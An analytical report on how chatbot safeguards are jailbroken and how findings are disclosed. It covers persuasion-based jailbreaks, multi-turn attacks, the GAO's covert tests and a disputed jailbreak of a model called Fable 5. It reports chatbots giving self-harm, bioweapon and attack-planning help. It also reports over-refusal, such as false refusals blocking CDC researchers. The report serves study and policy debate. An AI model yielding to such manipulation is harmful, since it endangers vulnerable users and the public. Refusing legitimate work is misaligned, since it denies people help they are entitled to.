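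| | Meincke and colleagues | Schoene and Canca | Fire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Help with making regulated drugs | Self-harm and suicide | Almost any forbidden request |
| Chatbots | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | ChatGPT (paid and free), Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Pi | "Leading" models, with no list |
| Trials | 126,000 conversations | One script per topic, with no count of repeats | No figure |
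| Result | Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent | Four of six failed on self-harm, two of six on suicide | Worked on nearly all models |
| Companies told | None mentioned | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, before publication | Several, with no names or dates |
| Companies' reply | None mentioned | Acknowledged receipt | Silence, or "out of scope" |
| Retest after a fix | None reported | None reported | None reported |
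| Withheld | The chemistry in sample answers | Full transcripts and the strongest prompts | The jailbreak and the answers |

### The Wharton persuasion experiment

Robert Cialdini, a psychologist on the Wharton team, is known for a book that sets out principles of persuasion. The team wrote pairs of prompts for seven of these principles. One prompt in each pair used the principle, and the other left it out but was similar in length, tone and context. The researchers used both kinds to ask three chatbots for help with one of six regulated substances, and ran every combination 500 times. An AI model graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The compliance rates include partial help.

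The paired prompts are the study's main strength. A bounty or contest can show that an attack worked, but a controlled comparison can also show which part of the prompt made the difference. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of chatbot and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one company's training.

The rates are less useful as an estimate of everyday risk. After a pilot test, the team kept only substances for which the chatbots sometimes refused and sometimes helped, because persuasion has no measurable effect on a request that always gets the same answer. With other substances, the 35.3 percent baseline could have been far higher or lower. The grading measured how specific an answer was, not whether the chemistry would work. Dolan (2026) adds in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that people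 checked only 70 of the graded conversations and that all the prompts were in English.

The full results also took a long time to appear. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, had come out ten months earlier. It covered 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model, and some of the requests were only for an insult. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 percent, a much bigger increase than in the later study. The researchers believe newer models are harder to persuade, which may well be true. They told Dolan that when a newer model recognized a persuasion tactic, it became much less likely to help. But the two studies used different models and requests, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much any company improved its safeguards.

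Advance notice would have achieved less here than it did for ChatGPT's leaked training data in 2023, because psychologists have written about these persuasion principles for decades and a company can't block every polite or flattering message. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Lennart Meincke, who led the work, would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. Still, a company might have learned something from the transcripts before training its next model.

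### Northeastern's test of self-harm safeguards

Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca tested whether a chatbot keeps protecting a user who has already said they intend to hurt themselves. At first the chatbots encouraged the user to seek help. As the conversation continued, some of them gave information that could have helped the user carry out the plan, although the user had never withdrawn that statement. A practicing doctor reviewed the answers and confirmed that some of the information could lead to lethal harm.

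Schoene and Canca made a contribution simply by studying mental health. They knew of no earlier jailbreak research on it, and the companies that pay for jailbreaks were concentrating on biological weapons. Their approach also differed from that of a company checking answers against a list of banned topics. They argued that once a user has disclosed a plan to hurt themselves or somebody else, the safeguard should become much harder to switch off. Suicide prevention supports this, because slowing a person down between the thought and the act can save a life.

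The measurements were much weaker. Schoene and Canca set no numerical threshold for failure, and they adjusted the wording of their prompts for some chatbots. They write that five of the six chatbots failed at least one test, but their table of results shows four. In the table, they also count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as failing on self-harm, although they write that it gave only general academic information and never listed methods. The paid version of ChatGPT failed both tests and the free version passed both, but this may not reflect a difference between the two products, because part of the free test may have involved a different model. When the free account reached its usage limit, the researchers continued the conversation on ChatGPT's standard model.

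These faults would make any ranking of the six chatbots unreliable. They matter less for the central finding, because one clear failure is enough to show that a product can endanger a person in crisis, and paid ChatGPT and Perplexity both clearly failed.

The study also shows how little an academic may learn after reporting a problem. The four companies acknowledged the report, and the September 2025 version of the paper mentions no further reply. Schoene and Canca hoped to publish everything once the companies had fixed the problem. Until then, they offered full transcripts only to researchers with ethics board approval, though the paper still reveals more about the method than it needed to. Without an agreed deadline or a promise to report back, the researchers had no way to tell when the companies considered the problem fixed.

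### "Out of scope"

Fire and colleagues at Ben-Gurion started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. Many leading models were still vulnerable to it, and the team developed it into a universal jailbreak. They then contacted several companies, directly and through bounty programs, and called the response "underwhelming". Several companies never answered, and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested reporting the problem another way.

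It is hard to judge who was at fault because Fire and colleagues don't name the companies that ignored them, say how long they waited, or say whether they tried the other channels. They also don't list the models or the success rates, so outsiders can't check which products had the weakness or whether it still exists. Withholding the jailbreak was sensible, but they could have published these details without helping an attacker.

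The companies' answer was probably accurate, since public bounties commonly exclude jailbreaks. But a bounty's scope determines only whether the finder gets paid. A company still needs to know that its product is vulnerable to an attack anyone can find on Reddit, and a researcher who has used the official channel shouldn't have to search for another. The Ben-Gurion case is weak evidence about the models and somewhat better evidence about the reporting system, which lost track of a report that should have gone to the right team.

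### "Harmless" and "already public"

Companies gave fuller answers when a newspaper asked the questions. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with its reporters. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Another came from a scientist in the Midwest who asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional reprisal. The scientists chose which conversations to share, so the conversations show what the chatbots could do but not how often they did it.

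Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said that the conversations did not contain enough detail to enable harm. Google added that its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's examples and found the information public and harmless. It also noted that he had used an older version of Gemini. OpenAI said that one of his examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. When the reporters got past ChatGPT's safeguards with a standard jailbreak, OpenAI replied that it regularly monitored for such weaknesses.

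The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the proposals "remarkably creative and realistic", and the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could follow such instructions but was concerned about experienced people using AI. The companies' reply is therefore more convincing for novices than for experts. The public availability of the information doesn't settle the matter for either group, because a chatbot can save people the work of finding and combining scattered facts.

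Google's position was also hard to follow. It maintained that the conversations were not detailed enough to be dangerous, but said its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests. The public has only the conclusion of Google's biologists, not their analysis, so it cannot tell whether Google was being reasonably cautious by refusing more than it had to or had fixed something that worried it.

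The companies gave these replies to a newspaper that is suing OpenAI over copyright, so they had reason to choose their words carefully. They may say more to a researcher in private. However, the Northeastern and Ben-Gurion reports suggest that even a reputable scientist can't count on a useful answer without press attention.

Researchers who work for the company may get faster results, but the arrangement can limit what they say publicly. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for its developer in the summer of 2025. It gave him a plan for a biological attack that disturbed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so its users can't take his opinion into account.

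### Whether the chatbots changed

A company's statement that it has fixed a problem is weak evidence until somebody checks it. Esvelt told The New York Times that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to stop it discussing a particular threat to agriculture. When reporters tested this, Claude refused to discuss the threat but suggested continuing with an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said Anthropic had designed it this way because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That may be true in general, but here the older model provided the information the new filter was meant to block.

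Repeating a test on newer models can show whether a company's products are getting safer. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, did this for FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the ranking of safeguards. They asked chatbots to argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused, an improvement on their predecessors. Google's had got worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak. The results don't show why the models changed, since each company had many reasons to alter its training, but customers can learn more from them than from a company's promise of continual improvement.

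University studies go out of date quickly because academics may need months to design a study, get it approved and get it through peer review, while companies release new models every few weeks. The Wharton results appeared in May 2026, and by July *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* was ranking newer models, for which the Wharton figures are not a reliable guide.

Companies sometimes use this delay to dismiss a finding, as Google did with Esvelt's. The objection is fair if the old model is no longer available. It is much weaker if customers can still choose that model, and weaker still if the new chatbot sends them to it. Researchers could partly address this by publishing their test procedure early and rerunning it on each new release.

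### Cisco's tests and its interest in the results

Cisco, an American technology company, sells products that protect businesses' networks and AI systems. Its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained information about biological weapons within five exchanges, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives success rates of 8 to 88 percent across 15 models. These numbers should not be read as success rates for biological weapons, because they match a broader Cisco report from May that covered subjects as different as profanity and murder.

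In the May report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model and made 6,986 attacks in conversations. Models that did well on the first test did not always do well on the second. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74 percent of single prompts but on 24.68 percent of attacks in conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 18.10 to 73.35 percent. Three Amazon models failed less often in conversations. The 88 percent figure came from one setting of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and the rate was about half as high with the model's reasoning mode switched on.

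Cisco covered far more models than any of the university teams, including recent flagship products, and named them all. But Conley and Chang tested the underlying models without the extra filters and instructions that a finished product may have, so Cisco's rates don't describe what an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude user would encounter. They also used deliberately difficult prompts. Most results for one model on one subject rest on just five attacks. Cisco doesn't explain how much of the grading was automated, while Wharton describes its grading more clearly.

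The two researchers recommend that businesses ask AI developers for more detailed test results or commission independent tests. They also recommend outside filters and continuous monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*. This is reasonable advice for a business that handles sensitive data. It also helps Cisco, whose sales benefit when a chatbot's built-in safeguards look inadequate. But Cisco has reasons to stay friendly with some of the developers too. According to Cisco's *Shields up*, it has worked with Anthropic on a restricted model, Mythos Preview, and has access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

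Professors also benefit from striking results, but they usually don't sell the remedy. A security company has reason to test for problems its customers would pay to prevent, and few customers are likely to pay for a study of how a chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager.

Cisco is a large company, but it did not obviously get a better response. Conley and Chang don't mention warning the developers before publication, and none of the five companies immediately responded when Cybersecurity Dive asked for comment.

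### How much harm the tests can measure

All four sets of tests measured what a chatbot wrote, which is only loosely connected to what a person could do with it. A convincing answer may contain a mistake that makes it useless. One study described by The New York Times found that ChatGPT outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. Other research, some of it funded by AI companies, found that chatbots could help novices learn certain skills but were not much help with the full series of tasks needed to make a virus. Studies of what people can do with a chatbot's help are better evidence of danger, but they require a laboratory, volunteers and a safe substitute for the dangerous task, and few university teams can run them for every new model.

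Companies have some evidence that outsiders can't collect. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into what OpenAI knew about its users. Since the summer of 2025, hundreds of people had reportedly asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons. Some got instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Biology and terrorism experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, according to The Next Web.

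Those records show who asks for dangerous help and what they receive, which no university can learn by writing its own prompts. They don't prove that anyone was close to building a weapon, and some users may have just been curious or testing the product. A company that tells an academic a finding is harmless may be relying on evidence the academic has never seen, or ignoring evidence that would support the academic's concern.

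The university studies also provide little evidence of how stronger safeguards would affect legitimate use. None of the three counted false refusals, so a chatbot that declined every question about drugs or suicide would have received a perfect score. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Schoene and Canca recognized this problem and suggested setting users' levels of access according to their credentials. Esvelt made a similar proposal for biology. A university team could test such a system by sending it both harmful requests and questions that a nurse or virologist would ask at work, then counting harmful answers and false refusals.

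## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report and the government order that followed

Schoene and Canca's warning about self-harm brought little more than acknowledgments. In June 2026, Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and within days the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. The responses differed because Amazon's chief executive could take his concerns straight to a cabinet member and parts of the government already distrusted Anthropic, not because of how dangerous each finding was.

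### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, where selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts.

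| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic withdraws both models for everyone |
| June 14 | Security experts publish a letter asking the government to lift the order |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
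| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was an export control, a rule restricting what companies may supply to foreigners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described it as the first to target specific AI models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone's access to the models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

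A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal letter came at 5:21 p.m. and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gave no specific details of the security concern. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

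### How the report reached the government

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

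This version, in which the government heard almost by accident, comes from people familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies had also called by Friday morning. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson said governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. The sources agree that the warning came from Amazon's leadership but leave open whether the administration had asked for it.

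Jassy spoke to Bessent two days after the release, so in either case Anthropic had known of the finding for two days at most. By comparison, OpenAI had 90 days to deal with ChatGPT's leaked training data in 2023. Amazon did keep its technique from the public, as coordinated disclosure requires. But that practice developed for testers who report a flaw to the company and eventually to the public, and it gives little guidance on when a tester should go to a government that can shut the product down.

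Amazon had conflicting interests in the outcome. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, it offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and it was one of the first Glasswing partners. It stood to lose money from a ban, so it probably wasn't simply trying to damage Anthropic. But it also develops its own models and could benefit if a competitor's product looked unsafe. Herrera and Nolan thought Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, though they couldn't establish whether he expected export controls.

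That tension had been building for months. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. Officials later approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might be linked to China. A person close to the company said Anthropic had quickly ended one global telecommunications company's access at the government's request.

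Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted, and the order is poor evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

### The dispute over severity

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how much this would help an attacker and how Anthropic had behaved when it learned of the finding.

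The administration's harshest public criticism was of Anthropic's behavior. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), an official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Another person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first refused to act because it didn't consider the issue real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused. The company also said the government had explicitly approved the release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had told Axios only that officials knew the release date and didn't object.

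Every developer knows that any model can be jailbroken, so the complaint that Anthropic knew this is weak. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Officials still insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. That same month, Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Vassilev is a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

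The complaint that Anthropic responded slowly or dismissively is more serious, but it relies on accounts from unnamed people who contradict each other. It is fair to expect a company to investigate a warning before calling it trivial. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had reviewed the report and compared the results with what other models could do, so it had done at least some checking by the time the order arrived.

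Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives fuller results. Many less capable models found the same weaknesses, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single demonstration could produce it, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had gained access to routine defensive work that the safeguards block only as a precaution, but not to any of the abilities that made Mythos unusual.

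Outside confirmation matters here because Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, on a finding that had led to the loss of its main product. The best comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave her the report privately, and in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she described its contents as ordinary defensive work that "should never have triggered an export control". She thought any attempt to block such work would make the model worse at defense. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer but was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

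Moussouris also signed the experts' letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. SecurityWeek counted more than 100 signatories, including people from Adobe and Nvidia. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting weaknesses but "not uniquely good", as CyberScoop reported, and that the order did not apply to OpenAI's comparable tools. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signatures are evidence of what security professionals thought of the models and the order, but they don't confirm her reading of the report. The letter was awkward for Anthropic, which had presented Mythos as better at this work than any other model.

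Much of the dispute was about what officials should measure. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and found that an attacker could get the same results elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell below the standard Mythos had set. On this view, the main danger is what the model could do without its safeguards, and even a minor jailbreak is alarming because somebody might extend it.

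This is a reasonable concern, but Amazon's result alone can't show whether such an extension is possible. The testing before the launch is better evidence. Anthropic's staff, private testers and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about severity, and a demand for a quick repair would have been easier to defend than a shutdown.

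The government may have known more than it disclosed. Fortune cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. Misuse by a capable attacker would justify urgency even if the technique were simple. But Anthropic's accounts don't mention any such group, and without evidence outsiders can't give the suspicion much weight. The dispute was also difficult to settle because Amazon's report was confidential and, after June 12, no outside researcher could use Fable 5 to check either side's claims.

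### The repair and its price

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. The staff due to meet the Commerce Department included Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind the 2023 training-data attack. The US official quoted by Axios said Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company made more.

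Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is compatible with the official's account, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs fixing. But Anthropic is summarizing a government test, and readers would learn more from CAISI's own results.

The main change was a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for variants of the technique, an important omission because a close variant got past OpenAI's first filter against the training-data attack.

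Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also causes more false refusals during routine programming and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Fable 5 already blocked an unusually wide range of harmless requests, because Anthropic had set its filters to stop anything that didn't look clearly safe. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can do everything that Amazon got Fable 5 to do. A user whose request is blocked and rerouted to Opus 4.8 may therefore get the same help. Rerouting requests makes sense if the aim is to keep people from building on the technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities. But it does very little to keep the material in Amazon's report from attackers, and it gives programmers with harmless requests a weaker model.

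As conditions of Fable 5's return, Anthropic also agreed to look for weaknesses in its own security, involve the government in planning future launches, and report misuse, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic says its commitments include quickly notifying officials of any significant jailbreak. Researchers who report one to the company should now expect the government to hear about it, even if they would have preferred to deal with Anthropic alone.

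### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June took place without an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four measures and adds up the points. The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

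Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak of Wren 2, the invented chatbot with the Welsh problem, that gives a moderately skilled attacker useful help with a few kinds of cyberattack. The tester reports it to the company in confidence, then publishes the technique a month later, before the company has fixed the flaw. The points for the first three axes below are invented, and they stay the same after publication because neither the chatbot nor the technique has changed.

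| Axis | What it measures | While confidential | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0 | Full marks |
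| Total | | 4 | 4 plus full marks for discoverability |

Publication alone raises the score, because the draft gives a technique no points for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum once it is public. The level also rises if the added points bring the total to the next threshold.

This is a sensible guide to urgency, since more people can use a published attack. But it means the score measures the tester's conduct as well as the chatbot's weakness. If the tester stays quiet, the score is lower, which may give the company a reason to delay the repair. If the tester loses patience and publishes, the score rises, and the company can blame the tester for a weakness that already existed. Reporting separate scores for the weakness and the current risk would avoid this.

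Someone else may also discover a technique that its finder has kept confidential, as could have happened with ChatGPT's data leak in 2023. The draft partly allows for this by giving full marks to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public". But if a trusted tester kept such a technique confidential, the finding would qualify for both zero and full marks.

Two other rules limit how far reviewers can adjust a score. Under one of them, if a jailbreak gives an attacker no capability gain, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe weakness in very widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the weakness.

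The other rule makes the calculated score a minimum. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance when a single answer is unusually dangerous or a repair is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. This stops a company from reducing an embarrassing score after calculating it, but not from assigning low points at the start.

The rule on capability gain would have mattered most in June. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would have started at CJS-0, and officials would have needed a separate reason to treat it as an emergency. That may well be right for this case, but the baseline includes other companies' products, so a jailbreak would be rated less serious as competitors release equally capable models with weak safeguards. If every leading chatbot would help with the same attack, each company could score its own jailbreak at zero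 even though the public was in more danger than before.

### Who should do the scoring

The companies developing the scale also sell the models it would grade, or have invested in the companies that do. They know the products best, and can test a finding on several models within days. But a low score could save a product from withdrawal, and the company that wrote the draft had just lost its main model for almost three weeks. Resilient Cyber doubts that others will find the arrangement credible, and compares it to software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities, which some do.

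The article favors doing the work at a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that system, but the argument doesn't depend on choosing OWASP. Staff from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are also founding members, so companies and government agencies would still take part without either group owning the result.

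Experience with ordinary software security suggests that officials could rely too heavily on the number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades, and US agencies long used its scores to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers factors such as whether attackers are using a flaw.

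Jailbreaks will need the same kind of context. A jailbreak that works on a customer service chatbot is less dangerous than the same one on an agent that controls a company's servers. The CJS draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level when they think the points are too low for the risk, but deployment is not one of its four axes.

Government scoring would remove the companies' commercial interest from the evaluation and let reviewers consider secret intelligence. The June order shows its main drawback, since officials acted on a judgment they didn't explain even to Anthropic. They also had a political quarrel with the company.

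An outside body should give the final score after hearing from the developer and the tester. It would need access to the models and would need to publish its reasons with the dangerous details removed. The CERT Coordination Center already does similar work coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, although it lacks the staff to grade every jailbreak posted online. It could start with disputed cases, such as when a developer calls a finding harmless and the tester or a government disagrees.

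### What changed for independent testers

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. This is an improvement on the "out of scope" replies that the Ben-Gurion researchers got in 2025. Anthropic has promised a review, but its announcements don't mention payment, a deadline for publication or protection from account bans. The program is also limited to cyber jailbreaks, so it would not cover a study like Northeastern's on self-harm.

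Independent testing of Fable 5 was difficult even before the order. Several organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Professional testers couldn't easily tell which model they were testing. A filter that reroutes more programming requests will probably make this worse. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it study and fix jailbreaks, which gives testers less privacy.

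Like Amazon, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator reported a jailbreak in June. Soon after the launch, Pliny publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. The security expert Bruce Schneier treated the claim as settled, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

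VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and that it hadn't confirmed the system prompt was authentic. The prompt matters little, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security risk. The answers matter more, and both sides could be partly right about them. Pliny may have obtained some answers that the safeguards should have stopped, but not found a universal jailbreak. Schneier's post reports no test of his own, and a few selected screenshots or transcripts can't show how often a technique works or whether the answers would help an expert.

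In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Pliny decided not to publish another technique, for fear of "model bans". The fear was reasonable, because the government had just withdrawn a model from every user over a finding that its developer and the one outside expert who had read it considered minor. But Pliny's caution doesn't show that other testers feel the same, and nobody else can judge an unpublished technique. Keeping a working jailbreak from the public can also be ordinary coordinated disclosure, if the developer gets the details and a chance to fix it. If Pliny told nobody, Fable 5's users were no safer, and Anthropic lost the chance to fix the weakness before somebody else found it.

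## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

The Commerce Department relied on a company's confidential report when it acted against Fable 5, but another part of the government had already begun testing chatbots itself. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks in the United States. They didn't tell the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on November 18, reports that all four chatbots gave information that an attacker could feasibly use.

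Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) points out that secretly testing private companies' products was a departure for GAO, which normally reviews how the government does its job.

### How the investigators worked

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four chatbots that Americans used most as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. In its report, GAO calls them Platforms A to D and does not disclose which letter belongs to which company.

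*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the full report, describes the procedure. The investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on free accounts and later paid for higher usage limits on Claude, Gemini and Grok. They first tried prompts prepared in advance from published research, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using what GAO calls common techniques for getting past safeguards. They planned to stop testing each chatbot once it gave them something that looked workable, or after 24 hours of work. Every test finished in under 12 hours.

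GAO then checked whether the plans would work. Investigators visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested and consulted specialists from a fire department and the electricity industry. They found mistakes, including some about the places themselves. They didn't verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. GAO counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out. This test is stricter than the ones most university studies use, because it compares the chatbot's answer with the real world, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

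Every chatbot refused requests, removed text or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past all of these obstacles. One company suspended the covert account only after the test had finished. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Catching an attacker a day late has some value because the company could alert the police, but the attacker would already have the answer.

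### The companies' replies

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their letters in the report. All four said they had improved their products since the spring. Google correctly added that the investigators had tested earlier models, but those models were current at the time, and the report took about seven months to come out.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. But the company said it couldn't verify the findings, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), and it objected to the comparison between models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, so Anthropic's complaint suggests that GAO held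 back the details the company needed to confirm them.

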